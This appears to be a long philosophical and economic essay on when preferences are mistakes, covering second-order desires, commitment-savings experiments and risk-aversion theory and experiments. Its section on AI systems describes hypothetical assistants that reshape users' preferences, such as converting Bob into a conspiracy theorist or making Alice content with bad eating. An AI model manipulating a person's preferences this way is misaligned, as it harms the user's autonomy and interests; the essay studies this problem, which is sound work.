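But second-order desires can be mistaken too. A man who grows up in a church that condemns homosexuality might wish he weren't attracted to men, and he would take a pill to remove the attraction. Afterwards he would fit in with his family and congregation, and he might never regret it. If he didn't, the pill test would count his attraction as a mistake, though many people would say the mistake was his wish to be rid of it.

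If he has this wish only because he believes that God forbids such attraction, the belief test may be able to explain what went wrong. If he is simply ashamed, we could ask whether he wants to be ashamed, but his answer would be a third-order desire that might also need checking. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only further desires, with no special authority. The economist David George has a partial answer to the worry that this checking would never end. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, he argued that it is usually a first-order preference that changes, so a person's second-order preferences often stay fixed for long enough to judge the change. This would help with the smoker, but not with the man from the church, whose second-order desire has stayed the same all along.

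The earlier self may also know too little. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say you can't understand what it's like until you try. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about, so their enthusiasm may only show that the change makes people like the result. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. In both cases you can't work out beforehand how much you will value the new life, so she suggests deciding based on whether you want to discover what you would become.

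People can often imagine life without a disposition because they remember it. A smoker, for example, can remember not craving cigarettes, but someone who has been anxious since childhood can't remember living without anxiety. If she refuses a pill for anxiety because she thinks calm people are careless, her refusal may be a poor guide to what she values.

### What people choose for themselves

No pill removes exactly one disposition, but people can sometimes stop themselves from acting on one. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) describes an experiment in the Philippines in which Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank to offer 710 clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so its only special feature was the lock. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year,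 average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the clients chosen for the offer than in a control group.

So a substantial minority wanted to restrict their own future choices. We would expect this from people who know about their own present bias, though some may have wanted an excuse not to lend money to relatives. The clients who declined might have had no trouble saving, or might have had trouble without realising it. Unlike the pill, the lock leaves the wish to spend in place. The experiment is good evidence about approval beforehand but weak evidence about regret, because a higher balance doesn't show that the saver was glad of the lock.

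Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin studied a question close to the pill in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), asking healthy young people in four studies about drugs that would improve various abilities and traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as feeling at ease with others, than traits like memory. This fits Armstrong's suggestion that people treat a disposition as a quirk when they could lose it without becoming someone else. But reluctance to alter a trait doesn't mean that the trait is a value, since a person may refuse to give up her awkwardness because it is familiar. The reluctance also depended on wording. When an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be who they are, rather than as making them more than that, participants no longer preferred to enhance the less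 fundamental traits.

Comparing answers before and after a change also requires people to answer consistently when nothing has changed, and often they don't. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed the answers of 404 people who decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants attended three to five sessions, and six cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs. Some participants seemed to have settled on a simpler way of deciding, while others just seemed to vary, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

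Inconsistency of this size affects the table of four cases. If a person departs from her settled view one time in ten, and the pill doesn't change that view, her answers before and after taking it will still conflict 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). An interviewer who asked only once before and once after would mistake some of these conflicts for regret.

It also matters when the person is asked. In the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked for up to ten minutes with a language model that acted as a thinking partner and didn't name any values or argue for a position. Afterward, the priorities they reported were 0.31 to 0.43 points more self-focused on the rating scale than those of people who had AI content but no interaction. The shift had faded by the next task. If offered a pill to remove a tendency to put others first, they might have answered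 differently right after the chat than at another time.

### When a machine can change the person

An AI system that looks after someone for years will face these conflicts and may also cause them. Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. This puts the assistant in the same position as the nobleman's wife. But the assistant may also find that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. If it aims for her future satisfaction, it will turn her into someone who eats badly and is truly content.

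The usual formal model of such a task contains the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one cognitive state to another. Every reward function rates every action, including those the AI takes while she is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent Gandhi's present horror at things he would later enjoy.

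In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him ordinary or makes him ordinary again. Ordinary Bob gives 10 to each step at which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him the theories. If he were a conspiracy theorist, he would give −100 and 100. Suppose he starts out ordinary and the AI does the same thing for three steps:

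| Who rates each step | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

An AI that judged each moment by what the person wants at that moment would convert Bob, because two steps of enthusiasm outweigh one step of disgust. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple settings in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one. If her average rating could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that follows this rule and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

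They compare eight rules, using several other characters. Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she had exercised, though, she would approve of such nudges, even for times when she is tired. A news reader enjoys sensational headlines but then loses trust in the service.

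| Whose judgement counts | What an AI that followed the rule might do |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Convert Bob |
| The person at the end | Convert Bob, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | Push Derek into poetry and keep him there; keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| The person as he would have become without the AI | Push Derek into poetry |
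| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Very little, even where a change would help him |
| The person now, about the next step only | Show the reader sensational headlines |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Push Derek into poetry, if they choose his ambition |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may rate the result below inaction | Nothing at all for Bob or Diana |

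The last rule extends the idea that a verdict is clear only when the earlier and later selves agree. Carroll and colleagues based it on the game-theory idea that nobody in a deal should prefer to pull out, and note that it also generalises a condition proposed in a debate about nudges. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that an illegitimate nudge might produce that judgement, and he wanted people to agree both before and after. The extended rule protects Bob, but it gives a veto to every self the AI could bring about. If the AI could turn Diana into someone who despises exercise, that possible self could block a nudge that all her more likely selves would welcome.

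Pettigrew has also proposed that a person facing such a choice should take a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves. If we do this for Bob with the first two rows of the table, doing nothing comes out ahead only if ordinary Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight, and someone still has to decide whether he should get that much.

Changing the numbers would not settle the matter. If ordinary Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, one might argue that he should rate it at −1,000, and then three steps would not be enough to make up for it. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

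Diana's ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, although Carroll and colleagues point out that Diana may be right to want some peace. Any relevant difference between them must lie in something the ratings leave out. Perhaps Bob's new opinions would rest on false beliefs and Diana's wouldn't, in which case the belief test could separate them. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish such cases, but they doubt that anyone could include everything that matters in every case.

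Later work has moved from choosing among a person's selves to regulating how one self becomes another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites their model when it criticises assistants that treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can change. They want AI systems to influence these only in ways that keep a person's values coherent, well informed and safe from manipulation, and that she endorses on reflection. Those conditions would probably stop an AI from converting Bob with falsehoods. When a change involves no falsehood, whether the person endorses it can depend on when she reflects. Gandhi would reject the pill if he thought about it before taking it, but he might endorse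 it afterwards.

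## Risk aversion as a case study: theory and experiments

Some economists attribute part of risk aversion to a bias in how people handle probabilities, while some philosophers think it is reasonable to care about risk. Researchers have also shown people the conflicts in their own risky choices and asked whether they want to change anything, so we have more direct evidence about risk aversion than about punishment or the trolley problem.

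A person's utility can curve, as it did for the agent that wanted paperclips, and this is enough to explain some caution about money. But two common patterns don't fit any curve of this kind.

### Allais's choices

Maurice Allais described the first pattern in the early 1950s. In the version economists usually quote, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, then between C and D.

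| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10 per cent chance seems nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is much bigger. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means:

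u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C means:

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so no utility function over money can produce both choices.

If you cover the last column of the table, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Under the independence axiom, that column shouldn't affect your choice, because both options in each pair pay the same there, so choosing A and D violates the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of decision on a version of this axiom, chose A and D when Allais gave him the problem in Paris in 1952. He then set out the tickets in a table, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

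Allais had a second example, and *How common is the common-ratio effect?* gives Kahneman and Tversky's version of it. People choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If we set the utility of receiving nothing to 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second requires 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives the opposite inequality, 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000).

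Some economists have suspected that people make these choices out of carelessness. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used a method that separates noise from preference without assuming any particular theory of choice, and found a systematic preference for both patterns. But Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, tested all the axioms of expected utility, not just independence, on each participant separately. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as transitivity or preferring a better chance of a bigger prize. Few people would defend those other departures as values, so a large part of the inconsistency in risky choice is probably error, whether or not violating independence is.

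### Rabin's argument about small bets

The second pattern is that people refuse small bets that favour them. Suppose Greta would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If curved utility explains this, winning $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. So the average dollar in the $110 above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the average dollar in the $100 below it. Because each dollar is worth no more than the one before, the dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. The same is true wherever she starts, so a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value to her every time she gets $210 richer.

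By the time she is $21,000 richer, this has happened 100 times, and a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. We can also add up everything she could ever win, counting in dollars at their present value to her:

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ...) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

Losing $2,310 would therefore hurt her at least as much as winning a billion would please her, so she would refuse a coin flip between the two. The economist Matthew Rabin published this argument in 2000. He used tighter bounds to show that she would refuse a coin flip that could lose her $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

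Even if Greta would refuse the small bet only while she was between $2,310 poorer and $21,000 richer than she is now, she would still have to turn down an even chance of losing $2,310 or winning $20 million. Hardly anyone who could afford the loss would do that, though many people refuse the small bet, so they must have some other reason for refusing it. An agent with square-root utility over its total wealth would refuse the small bet only if it owned less than about $551.

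### Caution as a mistake about probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, explains both patterns. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and a loss counts roughly twice as much as an equal gain. Greta refuses the small bet because losing $100 would feel about as bad as winning $200 would feel good.

According to the theory, people also multiply the value of each outcome by a weight that differs from the outcome's probability. They give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The next table uses the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992 and, for simplicity, counts money at face value.

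| Option | Probability | Weight | Weight × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 2,430 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 | about 870 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.20 | 0.26 | about 1,040 |

Lowering the probability from 100 to 80 per cent reduces its weight by nearly two fifths, but lowering it from 25 to 20 per cent reduces its weight by only about a tenth. The person therefore takes the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the chance of $4,000 in the second.

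Someone who considers probability weighting a bias will want to replace the weights with the true probabilities. If the person's utility is linear in money, the two gambles for $4,000 are then worth $3,200 and $800, against $3,000 and $750 for the alternatives, so her first choice was the mistake. If her utility is the square root of the money, the certain $3,000 is worth 54.8 and the first gamble 50.6, so her first choice was right and her second was the mistake. Removing the weights makes her consistent either way, but an adviser can't tell her which choice to change without knowing her utility function.

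The weights needn't reflect any false belief about the risks, as in the case of the unconscious patient. It is still natural to call the weighting an error, because one ticket in a hundred adds the same chance whether it takes you from 99 per cent to certainty or from 10 per cent to 11. Kahneman and Tversky offered their theory as a description of people, not as advice, and expected people to violate the axioms when they had no chance to discover that they were breaking principles they would rather follow.

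Probability weighting may also be only part of the explanation. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) varied which prizes from the two gambles would be paid together, and found that people's choices depended both on probability weighting and on how the options compared with each other. An adviser who removed only the weights would leave the effect of comparison in place, and that effect might be a further bias or a reasonable wish to avoid regret.

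### Caution as a concern with the whole gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in a book published in 2013, defends people who make Allais's choices. She thinks a rational person can care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble, as well as about how good each outcome is and how likely it is. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes, from worst to best:

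REU = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the middle one) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of the best) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and an improvement that she has an even chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its value. Suppose this is her r, and she gives nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2:

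| Option | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

She picks A and D, as many people do. The last column of tickets matters to her because it affects the worst that can happen. A guarantees her a million, and choosing B would give that up. She will probably get nothing with either C or D, so she has no guarantee to protect.

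The same r explains Greta's choices without absurd results. Counting money at face value, the small bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, so she refuses it. An even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $5,000 is worth −1,000 + 0.25 × 6,000 = 500, so she accepts. This assumes that she considers each bet by itself. The explanation would be weaker if she saw each bet as one more risk among the many in her life.

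Squaring the probabilities doesn't fit the choices between $3,000 and $4,000, because it reduces the weight by the same proportion when the probability falls from 1 to 0.8 as when it falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 fits both choices with money at face value. The certain $3,000 is worth more than the 0.8 chance of $4,000, which is worth 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880. In the second choice, the 0.2 chance of $4,000 is worth 0.12 × 4,000 = 480, which is more than the 0.25 chance of $3,000, at 0.15625 × 3,000, or about 469.

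Economists had used a formula like Buchak's since the 1980s, and the 1992 version of prospect theory weights probabilities in a similar way. Buchak adds the claim that the weights can express something a person reasonably cares about. So one observer can call r a distortion of probability and another can call it a value, and both will predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same ambiguity exists for behaviour in general, so we need other evidence to decide between the two readings.

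The main objection to Buchak's theory is that a person who follows it may reverse her choice after learning more. Suppose she has chosen A, and someone draws a ticket and tells her only that it is one of the first eleven. She may keep her million or swap it for ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Keeping it is worth 1 and swapping is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she swaps. With any other ticket, she would have kept her million. If she chooses A expecting this offer, she has therefore in effect chosen B, which she thinks is worse. If she foresees this, she will pay to avoid the news or the offer.

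Buchak replies that the person can make a plan for the whole sequence and stick to it, or foresee that she will swap and take that into account when choosing. In Buchak's view neither policy is irrational, even if it sometimes leaves the person worse off. Critics answer that sticking to the plan means acting against what the person prefers at that moment. If she avoids this by changing her preferences, she has not defended the ones she started with. The objection shows that her concern with guarantees has a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage is too great for her to accept.

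Allais's choices can also be defended without a new theory. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million might be much worse than simply getting nothing, because of the disappointment. If we count these as different outcomes, A and D can both maximise expected utility. But the disappointment has to be severe. If ordinary nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, then getting nothing with B must have a utility below −1. The disappointment must therefore lower utility by more than gaining $1 million would raise it.

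### Asking people about their own choices

The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested in 2010 that people should judge for themselves whether they are irrational. He counts a choice as irrational for a person if it would embarrass her once someone had analysed it for her. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this makes rationality subjective, since the same choice may embarrass one person and not another. Experimenters have mostly recorded whether people change their choices, which is easier to measure than embarrassment.

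In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several principles of choice with business executives in free-form conversations and concluded that many of their violations were mistakes. But the executives may have noticed which answers he favoured. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary prizes, showed each person an argument for the side they had not taken, and let them choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response.

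This sample was very small, but a larger experiment had a similar result. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Humphrey and Kruse repeated the design with real payments. Each of the 147 participants read an argument for whichever position, Savage's or Allais's, opposed their own choices. About 41 per cent violated the axiom before reading, and about the same share did afterwards, because similar numbers switched in each direction. Of the 60 who had violated it, 32 then conformed, while 31 of the 87 who had conformed switched to Allais's pattern.

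Before the arguments, about as many people violated the axiom by choosing like Allais as by choosing the equivalent of B and C. Afterwards, 50 chose like Allais and only 11 made the reverse choices. Nobody has a good argument for the reverse pattern, and most of the people who had shown it gave it up. But of those who had started with Allais's pattern, 17 kept it and 16 gave it up. The reverse choices look like mistakes, but people seem willing to defend at least some of the Allais choices.

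### Changing the choice or the principle

Participants in these experiments could change their choices, but they had not first said whether they wanted to follow the axiom. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck put that question to their own participants, 110 people who were mostly students at Ohio State University. They showed them six principles of choice as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for gambles. For each principle, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They then made 33 choices between gambles, some of which previous studies had found likely to produce violations. Finally, they saw each principle they had picked next to any choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or change nothing.

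To check whether people were just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also included the reverse of each principle. The reverse of independence says that if you prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble should flip your preference. In the laboratory, 83 per cent picked independence and 14 per cent picked its reverse. Yet 75 per cent of those who picked independence broke it at least once. An online experiment with 500 people focused on independence. The table shows what participants did about each violation of a principle they had picked.

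| Principle | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Kept both | Changed choices but still broke it, or did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Reverse of independence, laboratory | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

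The first row supports Savage, since people changed their choices three to four times as often as they dropped the principle. The other rows support him less. Online, people who had picked the reverse principle changed their choices to fit it exactly as often as others changed theirs to fit the real one. Only a quarter of participants had picked the reverse, and they did worse on comprehension questions. But their revisions show that people will change a choice to match a rule that almost nobody would defend.

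Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each principle separately. People revised their choices to fit a principle more often than to fit its reverse in only two cases: transitivity, and the principle that if you pick a gamble out of three, you should also pick it when one of the others is missing. Independence showed no such difference. Bayle and colleagues then tested the principle about three gambles on 451 new participants and confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated principles even when someone points them out.

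In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices 36 per cent of the time and dropped the independence axiom 17 per cent of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. We might expect the opposite if the axiom's appeal depended on seeing its logic. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret, but the results make it harder to treat every revision as a sign of insight.

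### Revisions about retirement savings

Independence may be easier to judge in smaller pieces. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke it into six simpler principles and tested them on 596 Cornell students, using imaginary decisions about investing for retirement. Under one principle, for example, it shouldn't matter whether you see a gamble in two stages or as a single set of final chances. When a student chose differently in the two versions, the researchers showed both answers together, asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both, and let the student change either answer, both or neither.

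The researchers also let students revise pairs of answers that were already consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised inconsistent answers 46.0 per cent of the time and consistent ones only 1.9 per cent, so they weren't just changing answers because someone had asked. By the end, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible cases, and violations of transitivity from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

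Students moved towards every principle except the one about whether a choice should depend on how things might otherwise have gone. This exception matters for the Allais problem, because people who choose A over B often say they would hate to get nothing when they could have had a million. That concern may be closer to a value than the other inconsistencies are.

The researchers also found no systematic change in the students' risk aversion, although the estimates were imprecise. The students could evidently become more consistent without becoming less cautious. A financial adviser could therefore correct many of a client's inconsistencies and still recommend a cautious portfolio.

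### When violations look deliberate

Herweg and colleagues thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method had made the principles look too attractive, because they seemed obviously right next to their absurd reversals and nothing in the display suggested a reason to break them. Their own experiment at the University of Bonn included 237 people in the main analysis. They left out the reversals, called each principle a "choice assistant" instead of a rule, and showed what both gambles would pay for each number drawn, so that participants could see when they might regret a choice. Everyone reviewed all their decisions about a principle together, whether or not they had broken it.

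One of the four principles was branch independence, which says that changing an outcome both options share should not affect the choice. Under this principle, the last column of Allais's tickets should be ignored. Only 40 per cent of participants wanted their choices made according to it, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment. In that experiment, participants changed their choices in 55 per cent of the violations of branch independence and never dropped the principle, but these percentages come from just 22 cases.

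In the Bonn experiment, the researchers looked at 948 pairings of a participant with a principle and found violations they could classify clearly in about a quarter of them. They classified 70 per cent of these violations as intentional, because the participant still broke the principle after the review and ended up not wanting it. They classified the other 30 per cent as mistakes, because the participant changed the choices and endorsed the principle. The two kinds were about equally common for the principle that one should never take a gamble with worse chances of every prize, but intentional violations were significantly more common for each of the other principles, including branch independence.

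"Intentional" may be too strong a word in some of these cases. A person who liked making her own decisions might decline the assistant without disagreeing with it, then leave her earlier answers alone because she saw no need to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck had noted that turning down a principle doesn't show disagreement with it. Still, the two experiments differ so much that it's hard to say people simply do or don't accept the axioms. What they accept seems to depend partly on whether the experimenter shows them reasons to break the principle as well as to follow it.

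### How much a revision proves

People may revise their answers to please the experimenter. The reverse principles and the pairs of consistent answers help to measure this pressure, and Humphrey and Kruse's results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. If it were, participants would have switched equally often whichever argument they read, but 53 per cent switched to Savage's side and 36 per cent to Allais's. In related work, Kruse found that people were about as likely to switch when they read both arguments as when they read only the opposing one.

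Participants who keep both the principle and the choice that breaks it are harder to interpret. They may think the principle is right in general but not here, or they may not have followed the explanation, or they may have been tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at the last. That difference could be due to chance, but in a version where people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

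Persistence alone can't show that a choice expresses a value. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) studied choices between two gambles, one of which was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for at least one amount. People went on choosing the worse gamble even after training. It is hard to believe they valued worse chances, so some probably still hadn't seen which gamble was better. The same could be true of some people who keep choosing A and D.

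Gilboa's standard would be more informative here if experimenters tested for embarrassment directly. A subject might be embarrassed by her choices but too tired to change them, or she might change them only to be polite. The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed about his preference reversal found his answers strange but had no qualms about them, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as embarrassment.

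### Where the three tests disagree

The belief, persuasion and self-modification tests can give different results for Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. Nobody in the experiment had false information about the odds, but a participant who picked independence and then broke it may have falsely believed that her choices fitted it. The final stage gave her a chance to correct that belief. Explaining the conflict to her can also serve as the argument in the persuasion test. Letting the principle choose for her is the closest equivalent to the self-modification test, in which she would take a pill that removes her disposition to break the principle.

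| What she does about the conflict | Belief test | Persuasion test | Self-modification test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the choice | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Drops the principle | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Unclear: she wanted the pill before but not afterwards |
| Keeps both | Not a mistake, if she took in the conflict | Not a mistake, if she followed the explanation | Mistake: she still wants the principle to choose for her |

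The tests give the same result only for the first group, which made up about a third of the violations of independence. They give different results for the third and largest group, where a participant stands by this choice but would have the principle applied to her later ones. She may have no settled view about independence, or she may want to follow it except when a choice feels important.

Another problem with the persuasion test is that its result depends on which argument people read. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, some people gave up Allais's pattern after reading Savage, and others stopped following the axiom after reading Allais. By this test, both groups' original choices would be mistakes. If the experimenters had given everyone the same argument, they would have found only one of these two kinds of mistake.

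For risk aversion in general, the answers depend on what the pill would remove. A pill that removed all of Greta's caution about money would make her willing to stake her house on a 51 per cent chance of doubling its value, and she would surely refuse that pill. A pill that removed only her dislike of small bets is more tempting. If she took the $110 bet a thousand times, she would gain $5,000 on average and have about a 93 per cent chance of coming out ahead. If she had refused because she didn't realise how the odds improve over many bets, her refusal would also be a mistake by the belief test. But she might know all this and still hate losing $100 so much that the money wouldn't make up for some five hundred losses. Her refusal would then not be a mistake by the belief test, though she might still take the pill so that losing would bother her less.
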